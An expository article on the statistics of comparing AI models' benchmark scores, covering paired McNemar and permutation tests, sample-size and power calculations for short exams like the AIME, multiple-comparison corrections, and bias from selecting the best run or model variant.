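Pairing is impossible if the two models took different exams. In Wang's example, one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second model may be better, or last year's questions may have been easier. With 30 questions in each exam and one attempt at each, the standard error of the gap is 12.8 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap. If exam years also differ in difficulty by a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as the student averages suggested, the standard error rises to 13.7 points.

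When two models take the same exam, any year effect that is equal for both cancels out. If their results also had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the gap between them would fall to 9.0 points. The comparison would be much fairer, but the 10-point gap would still not be significant.

A similar problem arises when both models took the same exam but only their percentages are public. For small exams, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing random values from each model's Beta posterior and subtracting one from the other. For A and B, the posteriors are Beta(25, 7) and Beta(21, 11). A scores higher in about 87% of draws, and the 95% interval for the gap is about −9 to +34 points.

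When question-by-question results are available, they prefer a Bayesian model that also estimates the correlation between the two AI models' results. A simpler calculation for A and B uses only the eight questions that one model solved and the other missed. If we first treat every value of the long-run share of such questions that A solves as equally likely, the probability that A is the better model is 91%.

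### Counting the questions that separate the models

The 18 questions that both models solved and the four that neither solved do not show which model is better. The evidence is in the other eight, which A won by six to two. If the models were equally good, each of the eight would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a coin. The probability that A would win at least six is

(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 14.5%

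because there are 28 ways to win exactly six of eight, eight ways to win seven and one way to win all eight. B could equally have led by that much, so the p-value is twice this, or 0.29. Statisticians call this the sign test or, for right-or-wrong results, the exact McNemar test.

The paired *z* of 1.44 gives a smaller p-value, about 0.15, because it relies on the bell curve, which is unreliable for so few questions. This difference can change whether a result counts as significant. If A won four questions and B none, the paired *z* would be 2.11, apparently significant, but the exact p-value would be 0.125, which is not significant.

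With one attempt per question, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless one model leads by at least six questions. If exactly five questions are solved by only one of the models, and the same model solves all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063. With six such questions, it is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. On a 30-question exam, a six-question lead is 20 percentage points. The required lead is larger if the weaker model also solves some questions that the stronger one misses.

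| Questions only B solves | Questions only A must solve | A's lead | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 questions (20 points) | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 questions (23 points) | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 questions (27 points) | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 questions (30 points) | 0.035 |

The AIME 2025 results for two small OpenAI models show why the overlap matters. GPT-4.1 nano solved eight questions and GPT-4o mini solved three. If nano solved all three of mini's questions, then nano alone solved five and mini alone solved none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.063. If they solved entirely different questions, the split is eight to three and the p-value is 0.23. We can't work out the overlap from the percentages alone, but neither result is significant.

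The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. With eight separating questions, a 7–1 split has a p-value of 0.070 and an 8–0 split has a p-value of 0.008, and no possible split falls between them. Only the 8–0 split is significant, so two equally good models would produce a false alarm less than 1% of the time, although the test permits 5%.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a version called the mid-p test, which counts half the probability of the observed result. For A and B, it lowers the p-value from 0.29 to 0.18. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and association between the paired results. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. For samples of 10 to 30 pairs, it averaged 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for the exact test.

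Fagerland and colleagues give an example with about as many patients as an AIME has questions. Among 21 children who had a stem cell transplant, seven developed overreactive airways and one stopped having them. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. They advise against reporting the exact test.

Under the mid-p test, five to nil is significant, with a p-value of 0.031, so the minimum significant lead falls from six questions to five, which is still about 17 points on a 30-question exam. That is a good reason to prefer the test for an exam this short, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

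### Several attempts at each question

McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result from each model on each question. If a model attempts each question several times, its result on a question is an average, such as three right out of four. A paired permutation test can compare these averages.

1. Subtract B's average from A's on each question, and average the differences to get the observed gap.
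2. For each question, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' results, which reverses the sign of the difference.
3. Recalculate the gap, and repeat the coin tosses thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one.

If the models are equally good, swapping their results should make no systematic difference. With one attempt per question, the permutation test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test, because swapping has no effect on the questions where the models agree, and the coin tosses for the other eight reproduce the calculation above.

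Suppose A and B each make four attempts at every question and again score 80% and 67%, or 96 and 80 right answers out of 120. The differences might look like this.

| A's right answers minus B's, out of four | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| +4 | 1 |
| +3 | 2 |
| +2 | 3 |
| +1 | 5 |
| 0 | 15 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 |

The models differ on 15 questions, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of swaps. In 1,472 of them, the gap is at least 16 answers in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.045. The gap is still 13.3 points, but averaging the attempts reduces its standard error from 9.3 to 6.0 points. The six-question minimum no longer applies, because a question can now count as a partial win.

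A permutation test should swap all of a question's answers together. The test in *MathArena* instead pairs single answers and swaps each pair separately. If A and B disagreed in 32 of their 120 pairs of answers, the same proportion as in the single run, A would win those pairs by 24 to 8, and the p-value would be 0.007 instead of 0.045. Swapping pairs separately treats repeated attempts at one question as different questions, so it exaggerates the evidence about new problems. The pairing is also arbitrary, since A's first attempt is no more connected to B's first attempt than to B's third.

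Some researchers use other paired tests on the question averages. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses the paired t-test, which resembles the *z* calculation but allows for uncertainty in the standard error. For differences that do not follow a bell curve, it suggests tests such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size before comparing the positive and negative ones. In its data, the two tests mostly led to the same conclusions. For exam scores, the permutation test has the advantage of testing the gap in accuracy directly, whereas the Wilcoxon test discards the exact sizes of the differences.

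Reducing several attempts to a majority vote can change what a significance test measures. *DRBENCHER* (2026) compares AI agents on 268 questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, and McNemar's test on the majority results of three runs gave a p-value of 0.243. No whole number of right answers out of 268 gives 18.4%, but 148 out of 804 does, so the published scores appear to be averages over all three runs, while the p-value compares majority votes. A question that a model answers correctly in two of three runs counts as fully correct in the vote but as two thirds correct in the average.

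### How much does pairing gain?

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to miss the same questions. If their scores have equal standard errors and their question results have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap between the scores by 1 − *r*. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. At those correlations, pairing would reduce the gap's standard error by 16% to 45%. Getting the same reduction without pairing would take an exam about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

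For A and B, the correlation is 0.35, near the bottom of that range. Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 and mistakenly says that pairing reduces the variance by a third. It reduces the variance by half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

Wang calculated the gains for two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. The last column of the table converts these figures to a 30-question exam by multiplying them by √(164 / 30) ≈ 2.3.

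| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | Rough equivalent for 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points | 25 points |
| Unpaired, attempts averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 18 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points | 18 points |
| Paired, attempts averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 5–9 points |

Pairing and averaging work best together because pairing reduces only question noise and averaging reduces only attempt noise. If the true difference between two models exactly equalled the gap needed for significance, their results would reach significance only about half the time, so a test can reliably detect only larger differences.

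Wang also offers the rule of thumb that, with one attempt per question, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This follows if the two models have the same chance of solving each question, and question noise and attempt noise each make up half of a score's variance. Subtracting one score from the other removes the question noise and doubles the variance from attempt noise, so the gap has the same variance as a single score.

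The rule lets a reader judge a gap from published percentages alone, but it can understate the uncertainty. The standard errors for A and B are 7.3 and 8.6 points, while the paired standard error is 9.3 points, because the two models do not get quite the same questions wrong.

Pairing helps most when the two models are closely related. Wang's SWE-bench comparison used two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. Pairing gave a *z* of 1.7 (a p-value of about 0.09). Averaging each run's results over five successive versions saved during training raised *z* to 3.5 and lowered the p-value to about 0.0005.

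That increase is close to what we would expect. Question noise is only about a sixth of the attempt noise, so averaging five results should multiply *z* by about 2.1, taking it from 1.7 to about 3.6. Averaging would usually raise *z* less for models from different companies, because they are less alike.

### What does a paired comparison need?

A paired comparison is possible only if someone publishes which questions each model got right. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, but only the overall percentages were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o was not significant after an adjustment for the number of pairs of models tested. A paired test might have found a significant difference, since both models probably missed many of the same questions.

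The evalci software takes a table with one row per answer, listing the question, the model, the score and, if needed, the attempt number. It can run a paired permutation test or McNemar's test and give an interval for the gap between the two models' scores. For repeated attempts, it can calculate intervals by resampling whole questions with all their attempts.

Its McNemar test uses the exact version when the models' results differ on fewer than 25 questions, and otherwise a bell-curve version adjusted to approximate the exact one. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both, so a tester with one run of the AIME may prefer to calculate the mid-p value separately, which a spreadsheet can do. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Python library, bayes_evals, for the Bayesian methods.

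The MathArena team publishes its models' answers, so anyone can make paired comparisons with them. Stanford's AIMS lab also offers the *MathArena* results as a table of 1,734 items and 104 test-takers. Wang asks other leaderboards to release results for each question, preferably with several attempts. If a developer cannot release them, Miller suggests publishing the correlation between the two models' question scores, from which a reader can work out the paired standard error:

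SE(*A* − *B*) = √(SE(*A*)² + SE(*B*)² − 2 × SE(*A*) × SE(*B*) × correlation)

The models also need equivalent prompts and settings, because a significance test cannot separate the effect of the set-up from the difference between the models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench tasks with different computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with the strictest limits (p < 0.01). With strict limits, the system stopped some programs for briefly using too much memory. Generous limits also let the model install large software packages and try solutions that would otherwise have failed.

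Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such coding tests until the set-ups are documented and matched. That figure does not apply directly to the AIME, where a model usually needs only to write an answer. But the AIME has a comparable problem, because a limit on answer length can cut off a model that reasons at length but not a more concise one.

### What pairing cannot repair

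Giving two models the same exam cancels the effect of that year's questions only if the effect is equal for both. If the questions suit one model better, that advantage remains in the gap between their scores. The later version of *MathArena* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% of algebra problems and 76% of number theory problems, while GPT-5 nano solved 86% and 88%. If an exam had three more number theory questions and three fewer algebra questions, Gemini's expected score would fall by 2.1 points and GPT-5 nano's would rise by 0.2. Gemini's average lead over GPT-5 nano across four competitions was 1.1 points, so this change in questions could reverse their order.

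A paired test allows for some variation in topics because it treats the 30 questions as a random selection. It cannot detect whether the examiners favoured one topic throughout the year, for the same reason that one year's scores cannot show how hard that year was.

Pairing also doesn't remove the effect of contamination. Suppose A had already seen four of the six questions that it alone solved, and would otherwise have missed them. Without contamination, each model would have solved two questions that the other missed, and their scores would be equal. The table of right and wrong answers looks the same whether A solved the questions or remembered them. More attempts would make the false lead more statistically significant, since a model that remembers an answer can give it every time. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there was no contamination.

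### Is the gap large enough to matter?

A significant difference may be too small to be useful. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other has a 61% chance. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, which is too large to tell the models apart. With enough attempts, the one-point gap becomes significant, as would any smaller gap that was equally consistent. Yet if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would score 100%.

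A gap that is not statistically significant can still matter. A led B by 13.3 points in the single run, with a paired 95% interval from −5 to +31, so the results are compatible with B being slightly better or A being far better. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how people interpret statistics, reports that readers shown intervals are less likely to declare an effect present or absent and more likely to discuss its possible size.

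How large a gap must be to matter depends on the decision. In *MathArena*, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four competitions and Grok 4 Fast averaged 90.6%. Running GPT-5 on one competition cost $4.83 on average, and running Grok 4 Fast cost $0.18. Even if a longer test confirmed the 0.7-point lead, many users would not pay about 27 times as much for it.

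## How many questions and attempts are needed to detect a difference?

Confirming GPT-5's 0.7-point lead over Grok 4 Fast would take nearly 8,000 questions with ten attempts at each. At 30 questions a year, that is about 264 years of the AIME. A tester can calculate such numbers before running the test, given the size of the gap worth detecting and a rough estimate of the noise. Anthropic points out that a test may turn out to have too few questions to be worth running on a particular pair of models.

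### From a standard error to a number of questions

The calculation starts from the paired standard error of the gap, *s*. If both models make *K* attempts at each of *n* questions,

*s*² = (ω² + σ²(*A*)/*K* + σ²(*B*)/*K*) / *n*

Here σ²(*A*) and σ²(*B*) are the variances of a single attempt by each model, averaged over the questions. They produce the attempt noise. The question noise comes from ω², which measures how much the difference between the models' chances of success varies from question to question:

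ω² = Var(*x* of *A*) + Var(*x* of *B*) − 2Cov(*x* of *A*, *x* of *B*)

A gap is significant if it exceeds *z*₁ standard errors, where *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. If the true gap is δ, the measured gaps scatter around δ in a bell curve. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the significance threshold therefore has to lie *z*₂ = 0.84 standard errors below δ:

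δ − *z*₂ × *s* = *z*₁ × *s*, so δ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *s*

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the sample-size formula that Miller recommends for planning a test:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ²(*A*)/*K* + σ²(*B*)/*K*) / δ²

The first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85. For 90% power, *z*₂ is 1.28 and the factor rises to 10.5, so the test needs a third more questions. The gap has a larger effect because it is squared, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

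### Checking the figure of 969 questions

Miller illustrates the formula with a 3-point gap, no attempt noise and ω² = 1/9. That gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

Miller's value of 1/9 for ω² is wrong because of the slip described in the previous section. In the example, each model's chances of success have a variance of 1/12, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is therefore 1/24, so ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With this value, the number of questions needed falls from 969 to 727.

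The error apparently remains, since the paper's online record still listed only the original November 2024 version in February 2026. It also affects a second example, in which ten attempts at each of 198 questions reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

The advice to write 1,000 questions still holds, but for a different reason. Setting the attempt noise to zero assumes unlimited attempts. If σ² is 1/6, as in Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty, detecting a 3-point gap takes 1,018 questions when each model makes ten attempts per question, and 3,634 when each makes one.

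### What can 30 questions detect?

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest detectable difference for a test of a given length. The table uses ω² = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6 for both models, with 80% power. Differences are in percentage points.

| Questions | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one AIME year) | 33 | 21 | 17 | 15 |
| 60 | 23 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
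| 120 | 17 | 10 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 300 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Even with unlimited attempts, one year of AIME questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points (four to five questions) or more. A smaller true gap will produce a significant result less than 80% of the time.

The first figure in the table is somewhat optimistic because the formula relies on the bell curve, which Bowyer and colleagues warn against for small tests. If two models are 33 points apart with the variance assumed here, about 43% of the questions are solved only by the better model and about 10% only by the weaker one. A calculation over the possible splits of 30 questions shows that the exact McNemar test detects that gap only about two thirds of the time, and the mid-p version about three quarters of the time.

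Wang's measurements suggest that smaller differences can be detected, because real models' scores on individual questions are more strongly correlated than Miller's example assumes. Under Wang's rule of thumb, the paired variance for one attempt at 50% accuracy is about 0.25 instead of 0.42, which lowers the detectable difference from 33 points to 26. Wang's HumanEval figures for averaged attempts, rescaled to 30 questions, imply a detectable difference of 7 to 13 points. Gaps of one to three points between leaderboard neighbours are still far too small to detect with one year's exam.

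The next table shows how many questions it takes to detect a given gap, under the same assumptions as the first.

| Gap to detect | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 328 | 92 | 66 |
| 5 points | 1,309 | 367 | 262 |
| 3 points | 3,634 | 1,018 | 727 |

Detecting a 10-point gap with ten attempts takes about three years of AIME questions, while a 5-point gap takes about 12 years and a 3-point gap about 34. These figures assume that questions from several years can be treated as one long exam. If the AIME keeps to a single paper from 2027, new questions will accumulate at half the rate.

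A tester with no earlier results for estimating the variances can use software such as Chandrahas's evalci, which can calculate how many questions are needed to detect a chosen gap with a chosen power. Its standard formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated, so it usually overestimates the number needed for a paired comparison. A slower option simulates models that tend to miss the same questions, but the user has to guess how strong that tendency is, and Chandrahas describes the setting as only indicative.

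### Models that are very similar

Developers often compare two versions of one model, and nearly the same questions are hard for both. If the versions' chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, ω² falls from 1/12 to 1/60. With ten attempts per question, detecting a 5-point gap then takes 157 questions instead of 367.

The higher correlation helps much less if each model makes only one attempt per question. It lowers the number of questions needed only from 1,309 to 1,099, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from random variation between attempts. More attempts reduce this variation, and 63 questions are enough with 100 attempts at each. On a single AIME year, the smallest detectable difference between two such similar models falls from 30 points with one attempt to 11 with ten and about 7 with unlimited attempts.

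### Models that are nearly perfect

The variance of a score shrinks near 100%, so detecting a gap of a given size takes fewer questions there than in the middle of the scale. But the gaps also shrink, because a better model can beat a score of 97% by at most 3 points.

Comparing improvements of the same relative size is fairer, so in each row of the next table one model makes half as many errors as the other. The calculation uses Wang's approximation that question noise and attempt noise are equal, with a correlation of 0.5 and ten attempts per question.

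| Accuracies compared | Gap | Questions needed | AIME years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 20 points | 24 | 1 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 135 | 4–5 |
| 96% and 98% | 2 points | 357 | 12 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 727 | 24 |

The estimates in the last rows are rough, since nobody has checked Wang's approximation so close to 100%. The same method gives the figure of 8,000 questions for GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast.

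The calculation needs no approximation if one model is perfect. Suppose the other model's accuracy is 97%, and each attempts every question once. The difference is significant under the exact test only if the weaker model makes at least six mistakes. For an 80% chance of that, the models would have to attempt about 260 questions, which is almost nine years of the AIME.

### More questions or more attempts?

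For a fixed number of answers, asking new questions of the same kind is always better than repeating attempts, because new questions reduce both kinds of noise. The table shows several ways to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power under the original assumptions.

| Questions | AIME years | Attempts per question | Answers from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2.2 | 442 | 29,172 |
| 90 | 3 | 11 | 990 |
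| 120 | 4 | 5 | 600 |
| 210 | 7 | 2 | 420 |
| 330 | 11 | 1 | 330 |

With fewer than 66 questions, no number of attempts is enough. Just above that minimum, a few extra questions save thousands of answers.

Good questions are scarce, however, while attempts cost only computing time. If a new question costs *Q* and one attempt by each of the two models costs *R* in total, the cheapest design has

*K* = √((σ²(*A*) + σ²(*B*)) / ω²) × √(*Q* / *R*)

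This is the value of *K* that minimises the total cost, *n* × (*Q* + *K* × *R*), for a given standard error. With the variances used above, the first square root is √((1/3) / (1/12)) = 2. If writing and checking a question costs 25 times as much as having both models attempt it once, 10 attempts per question are best. If it costs 100 times as much, 20 are best. For two versions of the same model with a correlation of 0.9, the first square root is about 4.5, and the best numbers rise to 22 and 45.

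Someone who wants to use only this year's AIME can't add questions, so they can only choose how many times to repeat it. Going from one attempt to two reduces the smallest detectable difference by 23%. Going from ten to 20 reduces it by only 7%, whereas doubling the number of questions always reduces it by 29%. The common advice to make ten attempts is therefore sensible for models from different companies, but it is worthwhile to make more when the models are closely related.

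### Why a significant result from a weak test exaggerates

A test with low power often misses real differences, and when it does detect one, the measured gap is usually larger than the true gap.

With one attempt at each of 30 questions, the standard error of the gap in the first table is 11.8 points, so only an observed gap of at least 23 points is significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the test detects it only when chance adds at least 18 more. Occasionally, the weaker model scores significantly higher by chance. The next table shows what happens on average for a true gap of 5 points, again using the bell curve.

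| Test | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant results that favour the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 attempt | 7% | 28 points | 12% |
| 30 questions, 10 attempts | 13% | 15 points | 2% |
| 300 questions, 10 attempts | 72% | 6 points | Almost none |

A p-value below 0.05 does not correct for this. A reader who sees a significant 28-point lead on one run of the AIME has reason to think the models differ, but should expect a smaller lead on the next exam. The distortion grows if researchers publish only their significant results, because readers then see only the exaggerated gaps.

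*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) alerted researchers who test language software to this problem. Its worked example has 500 questions and a new model that is truly 2 points better than the best existing one. The models agree on 90% of questions, the new one alone solves 6% and the old one alone solves 4%. McNemar's test has only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference (its power), and when it does, the measured gap is on average 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and a significant gap is on average only 1.1 times the true one. 500 questions would also be enough if the true gap were 4 points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of questions.

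Card and colleagues estimated the power of several tests in GLUE, a collection of language tasks that was then a standard way to compare models. The table shows their estimates for four of these tests.

| Test | Questions | Best accuracy in May 2020 | Smallest detectable improvement | Average improvement in papers claiming a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
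| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

On the first three tests, the typical improvement was too small to detect reliably. WNLI had almost five times as many questions as an AIME year, yet a new model would have had to gain 5.3 of the remaining 5.5 points for the improvement to be detected reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about half would have been significant. They suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them, much as testers have since retired the AIME for the best models.

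Their method also suits short exams because it doesn't need the sample-size formula. The tester assumes a true gap and a rate of agreement, simulates thousands of exams, runs the planned test on each and counts how often it detects the gap. With an exact or mid-p test, this method doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation.

The assumed gap should be the smallest one that would matter for the decision, rather than the gap measured in a finished test. In the previous section, A led B by 13.3 points and the models' results differed on eight of 30 questions. If those figures were exactly right, a follow-up with one attempt per question would need 110 questions. But a lead that catches a tester's attention is often partly luck, so a follow-up planned around it may have too few questions. Card and colleagues also advise against using the measured gap to calculate the power of the test that produced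 it, because the result only restates the p-value.

### When a few questions are enough

Detecting a very large gap takes few questions. Suppose GPT-4o's 12% and o1's 74% on AIME 2024 were their true accuracies, and o1 solved every question that GPT-4o did. Then 12 questions would be enough for the exact test to detect the difference with at least 80% power. In the same favourable case, where the stronger model solves every question the weaker one does, a 50-point gap takes 15 questions and a 30-point gap takes 25.

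Some problems are so hard that a single solution is informative. Wang grants that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. A model has practically no chance of guessing a long proof, whereas it could easily guess the answer to a true-or-false question. It is also unlikely to have memorized the solution, since none has been published.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of such solutions from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check in the programming language Lean. One solution proves the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard even to approximate slightly better than a standard method does. Computer scientists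 know no fast general method for solving NP-hard problems and doubt that one exists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the model's version "invents a completely new bizarre code".

This one proof shows that the model could prove the conjecture, so no error bar is needed. A checked proof is valid however many other problems the model tried first.

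The model's success rate depends on how many problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9.3%. It reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases, so the rate of full solutions is about 5.9%. Someone who knew only about the Unique Games Conjecture could not have estimated either rate.

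### The limits of very hard problems

Wang doubts that testers can make up for a small number of questions by choosing harder ones. If a problem is so hard that one success would be remarkable, the model will almost certainly fail, and the tester will learn almost nothing.

In information theory, a result with probability *q* carries −log₂(*q*) bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a success carries 6.6 bits but a failure only 0.014. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014 = 0.08 bits. A question that the model has an even chance of solving always gives one bit, about 12 times that average. A test of a few extremely hard problems will therefore usually end with every model scoring zero.

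Wang argues that the usual statistical standards apply again once models begin to solve some of the problems. Suppose A solves one famous problem and B fails on it. The exact McNemar test gives this one-to-nil split a p-value of 1, because when two equally good models differ on only one question, one of them has to win it. Repeated attempts could show that A is better at this problem, but showing that A is better at open problems in general takes more problems.

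OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 points in the success rate, if a second model attempted all of them and Wang's rule of thumb applied. Most collections of unsolved problems are much smaller, because experts must choose each problem and there must be a reliable way to check the answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with four runs per problem. A program checks the AI's solutions to some of the problems, and a mathematician confirms a solution before it counts towards the main result.

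For problems with checkable answers, accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. A fairly short test would detect the gap between B's 50% accuracy and A's 10%. But if a program can reliably recognise a correct solution, A will eventually solve every problem while B will still solve only half, so a mathematician who can make many attempts would choose A.

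Wang suggests that small, hard tests should give more information per question than whether the answer was right. Interviewers learn a lot from a few difficult problems because they can see how a candidate reached the answer. Similarly, when Moshkovitz read the Unique Games proof, she found a new construction, but also irrelevant citations and an argument she could not follow without AI help, none of which would appear in a score of one out of one.

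## When can a ranking of many models be trusted?

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally good and every test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about two of the 45 gaps would look significant on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests on the six pairs produced at least one false claim in 19% of 2,000 repetitions.

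The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation, it cut the rate of false claims to 4%. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the threshold drops to 0.05 / 45 = 0.0011, which is very strict for a single run of the AIME. If the weaker model solves nothing that the stronger one misses, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.0020 for a lead of 10 questions and 0.00098 for a lead of 11, so the smallest significant lead is 11 questions, or 37 points. It rises to 15 questions if the weaker model solves two that the stronger one misses.

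Mandujano Reyes also compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ran from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 gaps between pairs of models were significant before correction and three afterwards. For one of those three, a second, equally defensible method gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

### The luckiest of ten identical models

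Suppose ten identical models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, take the same 30-question exam once, and question difficulty is evenly spread, as in Miller's example. A hard set of questions lowers all ten scores equally, so the scores differ only because of attempt noise. The standard deviation of this noise is √((1/6) / 30) = 0.0745, or 7.45 percentage points.

The highest of ten values from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and the lowest lies equally far below. The winner will therefore score about 1.54 × 7.45 = 11.5 points above its true accuracy, and the gap between first and last will be about 23 points, or seven questions. The standard error of the gap between two such models is 10.5 points, so someone who tested first against last as if they had chosen that pair beforehand would typically get a p-value of about 0.03.

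Ten attempts per question would reduce the overestimate of the winner's score to 3.6 points and the gap between first and last to 7.3. More attempts help less if the models are equally good but do well on different questions. If their chances of solving each question have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score will still be nearly 6 points too high after unlimited attempts.

Economists call this the winner's curse, after bidders who win an auction because they overestimated what the item was worth. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on 14 AI tests. They split each test's tasks in half at random, found the leader on one half and scored it on the other. On average across the tests, the leader's score on the half used to pick it was 2.4 points too high.

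For the full tests, they estimated that the top score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from the two tests with only 50 tasks. The size of the leader's advantage also matters. On a test with 114 tasks and one clear leader, the estimate was only 0.18 points, because luck had little to do with which model came first.

### Choosing which result to publish

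A developer can produce the same bias with a single model by running an exam several times and publishing the best score. The developer might also report only the best-scoring checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) or only the exam year on which the model did best. The table shows how many percentage points the best result would exceed the true accuracy by, on average. It uses Miller's example again and assumes equally good checkpoints and equally hard exam years.

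| Results to choose from | Best single run | Best checkpoint, ten attempts per question | Best exam year, ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

Publishing the average of all runs removes the first bias. A developer can also choose a checkpoint using one exam and report its score on another. Neither remedy helps a reader who doesn't know how many results the developer left out.

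Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model and released the best. Meta tested them on a platform where models compete in direct contests, rather than on an exam. If 27 equally good variants each took the AIME once, the best score would be about 15 points too high.

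Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. Suppose a lead over a rival has a p-value of 0.01, counting only leads in that direction. If the company tried *k* unrelated variants, none of them better than the rival, the chance that the best would show such a lead is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That chance is 4.9% for five variants and 24% for 27, so the lead is significant at the 5% level only if the company tried at most five.

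Real variants of a model tend to miss the same questions, so a company testing several has fewer independent chances of getting a high score by luck. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The range is wide because the correction depends on how alike the variants are, which only the company knows.

Allowing for hidden variants often doesn't change whether a model's lead is statistically significant, because the published lead was already too small. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on more than 28,000 questions. Only three were significant even without allowing for hidden variants. Most neighbours among the 395 ranked models have extremely close scores, so we can conclude little from this result about models that are far apart.

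### From pairwise tests to a rank interval

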